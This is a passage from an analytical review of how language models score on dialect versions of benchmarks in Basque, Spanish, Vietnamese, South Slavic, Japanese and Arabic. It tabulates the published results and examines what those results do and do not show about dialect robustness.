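Bengoetxea and colleagues also tested two older encoders trained only on Basque text. With translate-train, RoBERTa-EusCrawl (2022) fell from 73.43% to 72.24%. BERTeus (2020) fell from 68.81% to 63.67%, the largest loss of any encoder on these pairs.

Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025), in *BERnaT*, trained a family of Basque encoders from scratch to see whether more varied training text would help. They trained one group on 1.22 billion words of mostly standard Basque, such as news, Wikipedia and web pages. They trained a second group on social media posts and on literature written between the 16th century and 1975, much of it in dialect, and a third group on both collections. They then fine-tuned all the encoders on the Basque translation of MultiNLI and averaged the results of three runs.

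| Parameters | Standard text only | Social media and older literature only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 67.31% → 65.21% | 61.89% → 58.50% | 66.51% → 62.30% |
| 124 million | 71.28% → 68.05% | 66.72% → 65.14% | 67.95% → 64.91% |
| 355 million | 74.93% → 74.05% | 64.52% → 63.68% | 72.79% → 72.82% |

The largest encoder trained on both collections shows no gap. But its dialect score comes from the full set of 894 pairs, and XLM-RoBERTa scores 1.44 points higher on that set than on the set without repeats. If the repeats helped the largest encoder as much, its gap without them would be about 1.4 points.

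The largest encoder trained only on standard text has a slightly larger gap but is more accurate on the dialect pairs (74.05% against 72.82%), where it also beats XLM-RoBERTa (73.21%). It would therefore be the better choice for a Basque speaker who writes in dialect. At every size, the encoder trained only on social media and older literature did worst on the standard pairs. It also did worst on the dialect pairs, except at 124 million parameters, where the encoder trained on both collections scored 0.23 points lower.

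### Western and Central Basque

Bengoetxea and colleagues report that encoders perform worst on Western Basque, as expected from its distance from standard Basque. The table gives accuracy by dialect for the translate-train set-up, using the largest version of each BERnaT encoder.

| Encoder | Central | Western | Navarrese |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 74.45% | 73.75% | 71.43% |
| mDeBERTa | 72.59% | 66.25% | 66.67% |
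| BERnaT, standard text | 75.47% | 72.50% | 69.84% |
| BERnaT, social media and older literature | 64.64% | 58.75% | 61.90% |
| BERnaT, both | 75.13% | 72.08% | 66.67% |

All five encoders did better on the Central pairs than on the Western ones. They all answered the same questions, though, and most of the sentences exist in only one dialect, so the encoders may agree only because the Central speakers received easier sentences to rewrite. Comparing each group's dialect score with the score on the standard versions of the same sentences would help test this, but neither paper reports that comparison. Which dialect scores higher also depends on the set-up. In model transfer, XLM-RoBERTa scored 71.25% on the Western pairs and 67.17% on the Central ones.

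The Navarrese scores say very little about that dialect. They cover just 63 pairs, so one answer is worth 1.6 points.

Ten sentences do allow a fair comparison, because two Western and two Central speakers each rewrote them. With three hypotheses per sentence, that gives 60 Western and 60 Central pairs with the same content. Bengoetxea and colleagues removed each group in turn from the full set and tested XLM-RoBERTa on the remaining 834 pairs. Its accuracy was 73.14% without the Western pairs and 72.70% without the Central ones. They take this as a sign that Western Basque is harder.

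The difference of 0.44 points amounts to about four answers. The published accuracies imply that XLM-RoBERTa got about 44 or 45 of the 60 Western pairs right and about 48 of the 60 Central ones. Each premise has three hypotheses, so one misread premise could account for a difference of three answers. Gemma 2 27B gave the opposite result on the same test, with 43 Western pairs correct and 41 Central. The test therefore provides almost no evidence that Western Basque is harder for models, though it may well be.

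Parallel XNLIvar could provide much better evidence, because it has the same items in three dialects. Bengoetxea and colleagues introduced it in 2026 without reporting any model scores, and nobody else seems to have published any. The data are available on Hugging Face.

### Generative models in Basque and Spanish

The table gives the accuracy of the two large generative models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, with each of the five prompts, first on the native standard pairs and then on the full dialect set.

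| Prompt | Llama, Basque | Gemma, Basque | Llama, Spanish | Gemma, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a label, no examples | 38.8% → 33.8% | 64.9% → 57.6% | 63.0% → 59.4% | 71.5% → 70.4% |
| Request for a label, with examples | 56.7% → 48.7% | 66.7% → 61.0% | 62.5% → 62.3% | 72.6% → 72.3% |
| Question, no examples | 39.6% → 31.5% | 65.7% → 57.5% | 62.2% → 54.3% | 73.9% → 72.8% |
| Question, with examples | 58.6% → 50.1% | 68.3% → 61.5% | 70.7% → 69.2% | 73.4% → 72.1% |
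| Expert linguist, with examples | 60.7% → 49.2% | 67.0% → 58.1% | 77.3% → 75.5% | 77.0% → 74.6% |

Both models scored highest on Basque dialects when the prompt was a question with solved examples. With this prompt, Gemma fell from 68.28% to 61.52% and Llama from 58.61% to 50.11%. In Spanish, the expert-linguist prompt worked best, with Llama losing 1.8 points and Gemma 2.4.

Without examples, Llama was close to chance in Basque. It scored 33.8% and 31.5% on the dialect pairs, and about 33% on the translated test in standard Basque. Three solved examples in English raised its dialect score to about 50%, so it had some ability that did not show with the shorter prompts. One of those prompts, as printed in the appendix, is a request for a label with no mention of the relation between the two sentences. This omission cannot be the only reason for the low scores, because Llama did no better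 with the question prompt, which does mention the relation. Gemma did well with both prompts.

The generative models, Gemma and Llama, scored 3 to 9 points higher on the native Basque pairs than on the translated test, depending on the prompt. The encoders, XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa, scored 8 to 9 points lower. Spanish shows the same pattern. Training on MultiNLI had given the encoders an advantage on the translated test. The generative models had no such advantage, and their results suggest that the native pairs are easier for a model without that training.

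The best encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, outperformed the generative models on Basque dialect. The 2020 model scored 73.21% with translate-train, almost 12 points more than Gemma's best result. In Spanish, Llama's best dialect score of 75.52% was slightly higher than XLM-RoBERTa's 73.72%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the generative models, which saw one solved example per label while the encoder trained on 392,702 pairs. But it does show that in 2024 a general-purpose model was a poor substitute for a specialised one in Basque.

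The smaller generative models were less predictable. Gemma 2 9B did best in Basque with the shortest prompt, scoring 61.19% on the standard pairs and 53.47% on the dialect pairs. With the question prompt and examples it reached only 49.11% on the standard pairs, so the examples that helped the 27B version apparently lowered the 9B version's score. In Spanish, Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.3 points with the expert-linguist prompt, falling from 62.80% to 56.46%, so it was mainly the larger models that had small losses in Spanish.

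### The same questions in two languages

The Spanish pairs are translations of the Basque ones, so a reader can follow the same set of questions through four versions. These are Llama 3.1 70B's scores with the question prompt and examples:

- 50.11% in Basque dialect
- 58.61% in standard Basque
- 69.24% in Spanish dialect
- 70.69% in standard Spanish

Llama was 8.5 points more accurate in standard Basque than in Basque dialect, and more than 20 points more accurate in standard Spanish than in Basque dialect. The choice between Basque and Spanish affected its accuracy more than the choice between dialect and standard.

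The smaller dialect gap in Spanish has two plausible explanations. Models are trained on far more Spanish than Basque, including a good deal of text from Latin America. The Spanish speakers also changed the sentences less, and a model's accuracy drops little when the two versions are nearly the same. Bengoetxea and colleagues mention both explanations, but their data cannot separate them. A fairer comparison would use Basque and Spanish sentences rewritten to a similar extent.

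Losses in some places may also be larger than the Spanish average suggests. With translate-train, XLM-RoBERTa scored 84.67% on the pairs from Ecuador and 61.54% on those from Tenerife. Non-standard spelling may partly explain the gap, but the paper doesn't report scores on the standard versions of each group's sentences, so the Tenerife pairs could have been hard even in standard Spanish. The published percentages suggest that Uruguay has only 39 pairs, or 13 rewritten sentences, which is too few for a useful score.

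### Vietnamese, dialect by dialect

Tran and colleagues tested ten models on VialectBench in 2026. Nine are open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the tenth is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The newest is Gemma 3 4B, from 2025. SeaLLM is adapted to South-East Asian languages. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 100 NLI items, with the dialect groups ordered from north to south.

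| Model | Standard | North | Thanh Hoa | Nghe An, Ha Tinh | Quang Binh to Hue | Da Nang to Binh Thuan | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55 | 56 | 54 | 56 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64 | 66 | 60 | 61 | 59 | 62 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 48 | 44 | 47 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 47 | 49 | 51 | 48 | 44 | 50 | 45 |
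| Gemma 2 9B | 63 | 65 | 62 | 60 | 57 | 62 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55 | 57 | 50 | 54 | 45 | 51 | 56 |
| Vistral 7B | 19 | 21 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| SeaLLM 7B | 46 | 48 | 44 | 43 | 42 | 47 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 76 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 69 |
| Average | 50.4 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 48.0 |

The Hue region, which here includes Quang Binh and Quang Tri, has the largest average loss, 4.2 points. Every model that had scored above chance lost accuracy there, and Gemma 3 4B lost the most, 10 points. The South has the second-largest loss, 2.4 points, although its rewrites were more predictable to a language model than those of any central group. With only 100 items, a few questions could easily account for this.

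Northern rewrites raised the scores of eight models by one or two points, and no model did worse on them. The eight gains are not independent, because the models all answered the same items. One or two rewritten hypotheses that were clearer than the originals would be enough to produce the whole pattern.

Tran and colleagues report an average loss of 2.82% across all four tasks, but the figure is in percentage points. The average score on the standard versions is about 62%, so the relative drop is about 4.5%. The Hue region has the largest loss, at 6.17 points, followed by 4.73 points in Nghe An and Ha Tinh.

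In Nghe An and Ha Tinh, the models lost only 1.4 points on NLI, compared with 8.3 on passage questions and 5.9 on emotion recognition. Averaged over the six dialect groups, the loss is smaller on NLI than on the other three tasks. One reason may be that the premise stayed in standard Vietnamese. Another is that several models had little accuracy to lose. Excluding Qwen2.5 0.5B and Vistral, which had no measurable skill on these items, raises the average NLI loss from 1.45 to 1.75 points.

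GPT-4o lost 2.8 points on NLI in dialect, nearly twice the average for that task and level with the largest loss of any model. Tran and colleagues describe it as the most stable of the ten models, with an average loss of about one point across all tasks. That average can mislead, because the model's stability comes from the tasks other than NLI. It scored 94% on multiple-choice questions in standard Vietnamese and in five of the six dialect groups, and its passage-question scores were slightly higher in dialect on average.

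The harmful-flip rates combine all four tasks, with no separate figure for NLI. The rate averages 6.54% for the central groups, and most models have a higher rate there than in the North or South. Mistral 7B has one of the higher rates and GPT-4o one of the lower. Mistral's flips probably come mainly from passage questions, where its score fell from 54.3 to 30.5 in Nghe An and Ha Tinh. On NLI, it scored four points higher in the Thanh Hoa dialect than in standard Vietnamese, so at least four of its answers must have changed from wrong to right.

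### Comparing the three languages

Researchers tested Gemma 2 9B on NLI in all three languages, which allows a rough comparison. Without examples in the prompt, it lost 7.7 points on dialect text in Basque and 1.6 in Spanish. In Vietnamese, where Tran and colleagues gave it only the task instruction, it lost 2.0 points on average and 6 in the Hue region.

The difference between Basque and Spanish is more informative than the comparison with Vietnamese, because the Basque and Spanish tests used the same questions, prompt and scoring. The Vietnamese figure comes from different questions, which were drawn from news articles and written to mislead models. Tran and colleagues also chose items with many regional words, which should make the gap larger, and put only the hypothesis into dialect, which probably makes it smaller. Nobody knows how far these two choices offset each other, so the results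 do not show that Vietnamese dialects are easier for Gemma than Basque ones. Region does matter within Vietnamese, where the questions stay the same, as Gemma gained two points in the North and lost six around Hue.

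## Commonsense questions in South Slavic, Basque and Arabic dialects

Models' scores on commonsense questions drop sharply in some dialects and barely change in others. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 36.5 points lower on questions in a Slovenian dialect than on the same questions in standard Slovenian. In 2026, researchers reported that GPT-5 did about as well in 13 Arabic dialects as in standard Arabic. The Basque results fall between these two and are the hardest to interpret, because one of the models tested had generated the dialect text.

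### Cerkno and Torlak

Each DIALECT-COPA item gives a premise and asks which of two alternatives is its more likely cause or effect. Ljubešić and colleagues tested ten models on 400 items in the Cerkno dialect of Slovenian and the Torlak dialect of Serbian, and on the same 400 in the standard languages. The instructions were in English and included no solved examples. The table shows six of the models, all from early 2024 or before. Guessing scores 50%, and "skill lost" is the share of a model's margin above 50% that it lost in dialect.

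| Model | Slovenian → Cerkno | Skill lost | Serbian → Torlak | Skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.0% → 59.5% | 79% | 96.8% → 92.5% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.2% → 54.7% | 84% | 83.0% → 74.5% | 26% |
| mT0-XXL | 78.7% → 54.0% | 86% | 76.5% → 71.3% | 20% |
| Aya-101 | 72.8% → 53.0% | 87% | 66.5% → 62.3% | 25% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.2% → 40.5% | all | 71.3% → 63.7% | 36% |
| Gemma 7B | 59.3% → 52.2% | 76% | 61.8% → 55.2% | 56% |

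GPT-4's skill above chance fell from 0.92 in Slovenian to 0.19 in Cerkno, the score a model would get if it could work out 19% of the questions and guessed the rest. Gemma 7B has a much smaller gap of 7.1 points, but only because it scored little above chance in Slovenian. It lost about the same share of its skill as GPT-4.

On 400 questions, a model that guesses will usually score between 45% and 55%. Only GPT-4 scored clearly above that range in the Cerkno dialect, so the other models' scores don't show that they understood any of it.

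GPT-4 scored only 4.3 points lower in Torlak than in Serbian, a net loss of 17 correct answers, but the difference is statistically significant. GPT-4 got 13 of the Serbian questions wrong, so at most 13 answers can have changed from wrong to right and at most 30 from right to wrong. McNemar's statistic is therefore at least 17² / 43, or 6.7, which puts p below .01.

Ljubešić and colleagues attribute the contrast to Torlak being much closer to standard Serbian and Macedonian than Cerkno is to standard Slovenian. "My body cast a shadow over the grass" is *Muoje telu je metalu sinca na traua* in Cerkno and would be *Moje telo je metalo senco na travo* in standard Slovenian. The word order is the same, but five of the seven words differ by one or two letters. A Slovenian reader can probably guess the meaning, but GPT-4 often failed to choose the right cause.

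### What ten examples add

In a second round, the team put ten solved questions in the same language or dialect before each test question. GPT-4's accuracy in Cerkno rose from 59.5% to 73.8%, and its skill above chance from 0.19 to 0.48. Its accuracy in Slovenian reached 98.0%, a gap of 24.2 points. For Torlak, the corresponding gap shrank to 2.2 points.

No other model learned to answer questions in Cerkno this way. GPT-3.5 went from 54.7% to 53.0%. Mistral 7B gained 22 points and Mixtral nearly 10, but they ended at 50.7% and 50.0%, about what guessing would give. Both had started well below 50%, which suggests that they often picked neither alternative. The examples probably taught them only to give a usable answer.

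To learn why examples help, Ljubešić and colleagues tested reduced versions of Mixtral's ten-example prompt. One version only listed the sentences from the examples, without indicating which were premises and which were alternatives. Another kept the ten questions but removed the answers.

| Mixtral's prompt | Four standard languages | Cerkno | Torlak | Dialect average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 69.1% | 40.5% | 63.7% | 52.1% |
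| List of sentences | 74.5% | 51.5% | 69.8% | 60.7% |
| Questions without answers | 78.6% | 49.2% | 74.5% | 61.9% |
| Questions with answers | 78.0% | 50.0% | 74.8% | 62.4% |

The bare list raised the dialect average by 8.6 points, compared with 10.3 for full examples. The team concluded that the examples helped mainly because the model learned the dialect from them, and only slightly because it learned the task. If this is right, a few dozen sentences of dialect could provide most of the benefit, and they are much easier to collect than solved questions.

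The table supports a weaker conclusion. More than half of the gain in the dialect average comes from Cerkno, where Mixtral never did better than guessing. In Torlak, where it had some skill, the list added 6.1 of the 11.1 points. The list also raised the average for the standard languages by 5.4 points, although Mixtral already handled those fairly well.

The wording of the instructions changed too. The prompt without examples had the premise in a running sentence and a question about which hypothesis was more plausible. The list prompt had an instruction to choose the more likely hypothesis, a reminder that the question was about a cause or an effect, and labelled lines for the premise and hypotheses. Some of the improvement may come from these clearer instructions. Replacing the dialect list with ordinary Slovenian sentences, while keeping the instructions the same, would have separated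 the two effects.

### GPT-4 with lists, dictionaries and reasoning steps

The competition used 500 withheld questions per dialect and added Chakavian, a Croatian dialect for which competitors received no training material. *VarDial Evaluation Campaign 2024* (Chifu, Glavaš and colleagues, 2024) gives the official results. Two teams used GPT-4, so their results can be used to compare several ways of helping the same model.

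| What GPT-4 received | Cerkno | Chakavian | Torlak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ljubešić and colleagues: question only | 59.4% | 75.4% | 90.8% |
| Same team: list of dialect sentences | 69.6% | 84.6% | 94.6% |
| Same team: ten questions without answers | 73.4% | 89.0% | 97.4% |
| Perak and colleagues: question only, different wording | 66.4% | 77.4% | 89.4% |
| Same team: dictionary | 68.8% | 76.0% | not run |
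| Same team: reasoning steps | 60.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |
| Same team: reasoning steps and dictionary | 70.8% | 76.4% | not run |

The lists come from the first ten test questions, for which the text was available but not the answers. They helped GPT-4 in all three dialects, most of all in the most distant one. GPT-4's starting scores were above chance, so its results are better evidence than Mixtral's.

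How much of the gain comes from the sentences depends on the baseline. *Incorporating Dialect Understanding Into LLM Using RAG and Prompt Engineering Techniques*, by the second team, Perak, Beliga and Meštrović (2024), also reports a GPT-4 run without examples, which scored 7 points higher in Cerkno than the first team's. Chifu and colleagues attribute the difference to a better-worded prompt, which began with a statement that the question was a reasoning task. Measured from the higher of the two baselines in each dialect, the sentences add 3.2 points in Cerkno, 7.2 in Chakavian and 3.8 in Torlak. GPT-4 probably learned something about the dialects from the sentences, but much less in Cerkno than the first comparison suggests.

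The dictionary entries translated dialect words for GPT-4, from Cerkno into Slovenian and from Chakavian into English. With the simple prompt they made little difference, raising the score by 2.4 points in Cerkno and lowering it by 1.4 in Chakavian. Chifu and colleagues suggest that word meanings help more where the model understands less to begin with.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered its accuracy in every dialect, by as much as 11 points in Chakavian, but raised it in the standard languages. Adding the dictionary to that prompt raised accuracy by 10 points in both Cerkno and Chakavian. One possible explanation is that a misread word is more likely to lead to a wrong answer when the model bases several reasoning steps on it, and a dictionary prevents the misreading. This is a guess, because nobody examined the reasoning.

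The most complex approach tested by Perak and colleagues, with reasoning and a dictionary, performed best in their Cerkno runs. In Chakavian, their simplest prompt scored one point higher, so their claim that the most complex approach performed best does not hold there.

The official results don't include standard Croatian, so the gap for Chakavian is an estimate. GPT-4 scored 96.0% on the 400 Croatian training questions and 75.4% on the 500 Chakavian test questions, a difference of about 20 points. The training and test questions seem to be about equally hard, because GPT-4's scores on them were almost the same in Cerkno and within two points in Torlak. By this estimate, Chakavian falls between Cerkno and Torlak in difficulty.

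### Fine-tuning and synthetic dialect

Few organisations can fine-tune GPT-4, so other teams worked with open models. One group among Ljubešić and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral on 400 COPA questions, either in English or in the standard language closest to each dialect. Its average score over the three dialects rose from 60.0% to between 63.2% and 63.4%. When the model was given the list of about thirty dialect sentences instead, without any training, it scored 63.9%.

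The language of the training questions made no difference to test scores. On the 100 development questions per language, the model had scored several points higher on the dialects when trained in the nearest standard language than when trained in English. Chifu and colleagues infer from the test results that fine-tuning taught the model the task but not the dialect.

A more ambitious attempt used artificial training data. Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Data-Augmentation-Based Dialectal Adaptation for LLM*, expanded the training set in several ways:

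- They swapped each premise with its correct alternative, so that a question about a cause became one about an effect.
- They took English questions that GPT-4 had written and machine-translated them into the four standard languages.
- They gave Claude 3, a 2024 model, some conversion rules from a language forum and a few translated song lyrics, and had it turn the Croatian training questions into Chakavian.

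The synthetic Chakavian was poor. For "The girl found a bug in her cereal", a human translator wrote *Mlada je našla neko blago va žitaricah*, while Claude wrote *Divojka je našla buba u žitarican*. The researchers counted three correct words in Claude's version of that item.

They trained Aya-101 on various mixtures of this data and compared the trained versions with plain Aya-101, which received only four solved examples. Plain Aya had the best average, 76.3%. Some trained versions did better in a single dialect, but by at most 0.6 points in Cerkno, 0.4 in Chakavian and 0.8 in Torlak, or two to four answers out of 500. The substantial gains from augmentation reported in the paper's abstract did appear on the 100 development questions, where training on one mixture raised Aya's Cerkno score from 62% to 70%. On the test questions, the version trained on that mixture scored 68.2%, slightly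 below plain Aya's 69.4%.

Plain Aya's result is more surprising than the effect of the training. In Ljubešić and colleagues' tests, it scored 53.0% in Cerkno without examples, and adding examples made it worse. Faisal and Anastasopoulos used a different prompt with only four examples, all of the same type as the question (cause or effect). The test questions also differed, but GPT-4 did equally well on both sets in Cerkno, so the prompt probably explains most of the 16-point difference. Aya reached 75.6% in Chakavian even though the four examples were in standard Croatian.

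Encoders did badly. BERTić, trained on Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian text, averaged at most 64.0%, and another team's entry with the smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa averaged 55.2%. The large version of XLM-RoBERTa did well on Basque NLI, but that task gave it far more training data than COPA, which has only 400 training questions per language. In a trial by Faisal and Anastasopoulos, XLM-RoBERTa reached only 54% in standard Croatian after training, so its low dialect scores mostly reflect a failure to learn the task.

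### Newer models on South Slavic dialects

The models in this competition are now almost three years old. The group behind DIALECT-COPA has since built an online platform that compares models on South Slavic languages and dialects. According to Kuzman Pungeršek's *CLASSLA Annual Recap* (2025), the platform covers COPA and PIQA-family questions. In *CLASSLA LLM Evaluation Dashboard for South Slavic Languages* (2026), she invited researchers to use it.

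On the parallel questions in *Global PIQA*, the best scores differed by 7 points for Cerkno, 8 for Chakavian and zero for Torlak. These results suggest that much has changed, but the two tests are too different for the drop from GPT-4's 36.5 points to 7 to measure progress. Torlak is still the easiest of the three dialects, and the best models no longer seem to fail on Cerkno.

### Five-sentence stories in Basque

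BasPhyCo, the 2026 Basque test, requires more than choosing between two alternatives. In one of its plausible five-sentence stories, George fills a glass with water, puts it in the microwave and turns the microwave on. The water gets hot, and he puts a tea bag in it. An implausible version swaps two sentences or replaces one, for instance with "The water got cold."

Bengoetxea and colleagues score the answers in three tiers:

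1. Accuracy is the share of stories that the model correctly classifies as plausible or implausible.
2. Consistency also requires the model to identify the sentences that conflict, such as the one about turning on the microwave and the one about cold water.
3. Verifiability also requires it to name the physical state involved, here temperature, from a list of 14.

A story counts at one tier only if the model got it right at the previous tier. Judging by the published percentages, the second and third tiers apply to the 239 implausible stories. All models received three solved examples. Each cell below gives the score in standard Basque, then in Western Basque.

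| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.83% → 74.16% | 47.70% → 35.56% | 26.78% → 17.57% |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | 81.46% → 80.34% | 48.12% → 46.86% | 30.54% → 28.03% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.30% → 51.12% | 11.30% → 9.62% | 5.02% → 4.18% |
| Latxa 3.1 8B | 65.45% → 63.48% | 23.43% → 17.99% | 8.79% → 9.21% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.36% → 57.87% | 24.27% → 18.41% | 8.37% → 6.69% |
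| Gemma 2 9B | 66.01% → 64.61% | 25.10% → 21.34% | 7.53% → 5.44% |

The large Llama model, from 2024, loses about 9 to 12 points at every tier. Scores fall from tier to tier, so a similar loss in points becomes a larger share of the score. The model correctly classified 302 stories in standard Basque and 264 in Western Basque, a drop of 13%. It fully explained 64 implausible stories in standard Basque and 42 in Western Basque, a drop of 34%.

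The large Latxa model, from 2025, classified 290 stories correctly in standard Basque and 286 in Western Basque. A net loss of four answers cannot be significant under McNemar's test, however many answers flipped. Llama's net loss of 38 is significant even if as many answers flipped as its scores allow, at least when each story counts as independent. (They are not quite independent, since the versions of a story share most of their sentences.)

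The difference is clearest for the 122 implausible stories with swapped sentences. In standard Basque, the large Latxa and Llama models each fully explained 22 of them. In Western Basque, Latxa fully explained 21 and Llama only 8.

### How a shift in answers hides a loss

Gemma 2 9B is less robust than Latxa, despite an accuracy gap of only 1.4 points. The difference shows in the counts behind the accuracy figures, which can be derived from the scores Bengoetxea and colleagues give for each type of story.

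| Type of story | Number | Correct in standard | Correct in Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible, sentences swapped | 122 | 63 | 81 |
| Implausible, one sentence replaced | 117 | 85 | 80 |
| Plausible | 117 | 87 | 69 |
| All | 356 | 235 | 230 |

Gemma answered "implausible" for 178 stories in standard Basque and 209 in Western Basque. It therefore recognised 18 more of the swapped stories in dialect and 18 fewer of the plausible ones, without getting better at noticing the wrong order of events. Two thirds of the stories are implausible, so a program that always gave that answer would score 67.1%, more than Gemma did in either version.

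Averaging the accuracies on plausible and implausible stories removes this advantage. By that measure, Gemma falls from 68.1% to 63.2% in dialect, a gap of about 5 points instead of 1.4. Consistency also falls. In dialect, Gemma labelled 13 more of the implausible stories correctly but found the conflicting sentences in 9 fewer.

Perhaps Gemma treated unfamiliar spelling as a sign of an unlikely event. Llama 3.1 70B did not. In dialect, it got worse on all three types of story and answered "implausible" less often.

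The low scores of models trained for Italian have a similar cause. Minerva 7B scored 36.52% in standard Basque and 38.48% in Western Basque. Both scores are close to the 32.9% that a program would get by calling every story plausible, so the higher score in dialect is not evidence of skill.

### A model tested on its own writing

Bengoetxea and colleagues attribute Latxa's small losses to its training on Basque, but Latxa also wrote the Western stories. Their catalog lists the 70-billion-parameter version as the one used, and that size scored highest on the stories.

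A language model generates wording to which it gives a high probability. The Western stories, which Latxa generated, are therefore likely to contain words, spellings and constructions that are probable under Latxa, including its mistakes. Llama was tested on the same text without having generated it, and some of its 10.7-point loss may come from words that Latxa invented.

The smaller Latxa model did not write the stories, so its results offer a partial check on the researchers' reading. Its accuracy fell by 2.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the Llama model of the same size, which supports that reading. When plausible and implausible stories are weighted equally, the losses are closer, at 2.8 and 4.6 points. At the second tier, the small Latxa lost more than the small Llama. It found the conflict in 56 stories in standard Basque and 43 in Western Basque, while the small Llama found it in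 27 and 23. The small Latxa is still the better of the two in dialect, but it loses more than the 70B version, which was almost unaffected. The check is only partial because the two Latxa models presumably share much of their training data and may favour similar wording.

Japanese provides a cleaner comparison, although on a different task. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026), models translated sentences into English from standard Japanese and from 20 dialects. Human speakers produced the dialect versions. The models included Llama 3.1 8B and Swallow, a version of it adapted to Japanese. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation.

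| Sentence set | Llama 3.1 8B | Loss | Swallow 8B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.274 → 0.230 | 0.044 | 0.322 → 0.272 | 0.050 |
| Second | 0.280 → 0.203 | 0.077 | 0.330 → 0.255 | 0.075 |

Swallow translated both varieties better than Llama did, but its translations worsened about as much as Llama's when the input changed to dialect. If the same holds for Basque, training on the language should make Latxa more accurate overall without removing most of its dialect gap. Basque may differ, since Latxa's training probably included a good deal of Western Basque. Latxa might do much worse in Zuberoan.

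Both explanations probably contribute, but the published scores are not enough to tell how much each does. Without having people write the Western stories, researchers could still test the models on the second Western version that Bengoetxea and colleagues made for their catalog, which keeps standard spelling. This would show how much of Llama's loss comes from spelling, but it would not remove the circularity, because Latxa generated that version too. The version with standard spelling may also contain fewer errors. For example, its sentence about the technician who has not arrived uses the correct auxiliary *da*, while the version with free spelling uses *dau*, which does not go with a verb like "arrive".

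### Thirteen Arabic dialects

Arabic speakers write in Modern Standard Arabic and speak dialects that differ from it, and from each other, in sounds, words and grammar. An earlier test collection, AraDiCE by Mousi and colleagues, includes standard Arabic, Egyptian and Levantine versions of questions from PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about everyday objects. *Fanar* (2025), a paper on an Arabic AI platform, calls the dialect versions human translations, but *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), which introduces a competing test, describes AraDiCE as largely machine translation that people then corrected.

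The most extensive results come from *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026). The test has 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 countries, each in both standard Arabic and the country's dialect. The model reads a conversation and chooses the culturally appropriate reply from three. In one example, a wedding guest asks why a man is carrying an incense burner through the room. The correct answer is that he is perfuming the guests to honour them, and the wrong answers are that he is disinfecting the hall or performing a folk show (retold in MBZUAI's *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding*, 2026).

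The questions are thus about Arab life from the start and still parallel, so a parallel test need not import its content from American English the way the COPA and MultiNLI versions do. *COPAL-ID*, by Wibowo, Fuadi and colleagues, takes a similar approach for Indonesia. Native writers composed its COPA-style questions about local life, which exist in both standard Indonesian and the everyday speech of Jakarta.

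An OpenAI model drafted the Arabic conversations, and 26 native speakers revised them and put them into dialect. The speakers also evened out the length and tone of the three replies, because the correct one had often stood out. In a final check of 60 conversations per country, the reviewers compared the content of the standard and dialect replies, among other things, and found one or two minor problems per country.

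The table gives accuracy in standard Arabic, then in dialect. In the second condition, the prompt also named the country and region. Guessing scores 33.3%.

| Model | No country named | Gap | Country named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% → 94.8% | −0.5 | 95.3% → 94.8% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% → 93.9% | 0.3 | 95.0% → 93.9% | 1.1 |
| SILMA 9B | 78.3% → 71.6% | 6.7 | 78.4% → 71.4% | 7.0 |
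| Hala 9B | 77.9% → 73.3% | 4.6 | 82.0% → 76.3% | 5.7 |
| Jais 2 8B | 74.0% → 71.0% | 3.0 | 76.6% → 73.1% | 3.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% → 60.9% | 6.2 | 71.0% → 64.3% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6% → 41.2% | 4.4 | 47.3% → 43.0% | 4.3 |
| Fanar 9B | 39.1% → 35.0% | 4.1 | 61.8% → 53.4% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.4% → 35.4% | 0.0 | 38.0% → 36.8% | 1.2 |

On these questions, GPT-5, from 2025, did worse in dialect only when the prompt named the country, although MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where most of the team works, announced that every model did worse in dialect. Without the country named, GPT-5 gave about 17 more correct answers in dialect, out of 3,471, a difference that could be chance. Qwen3 8B shows no gap either, because it was close to guessing in both versions.

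Most of the smaller models do have a real gap between the two varieties. SILMA, a 2024 model built for Arabic, lost 6.7 points, or more than 230 answers, far more than chance would explain on a test of this size. Specialising in Arabic raised accuracy more reliably than it reduced the gap. SILMA, Hala and Jais 2 all beat Gemma 2 9B in both varieties, but SILMA's loss was slightly larger than Gemma's 6.2 points. Training in the language did not by itself make a model robust to its dialects, as was also the case with Swallow in Japanese.

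Naming the country widened the gap for 11 of the 12 models in the study, probably because a dialect already reveals roughly where a conversation takes place. A conversation about a wedding in standard Arabic could be set in any Arab country, while one in Emirati dialect hints at its setting, which may also hint at the right custom. When the country isn't named, the dialect version therefore gives the model slightly more information, which offsets some of the difficulty of reading it.

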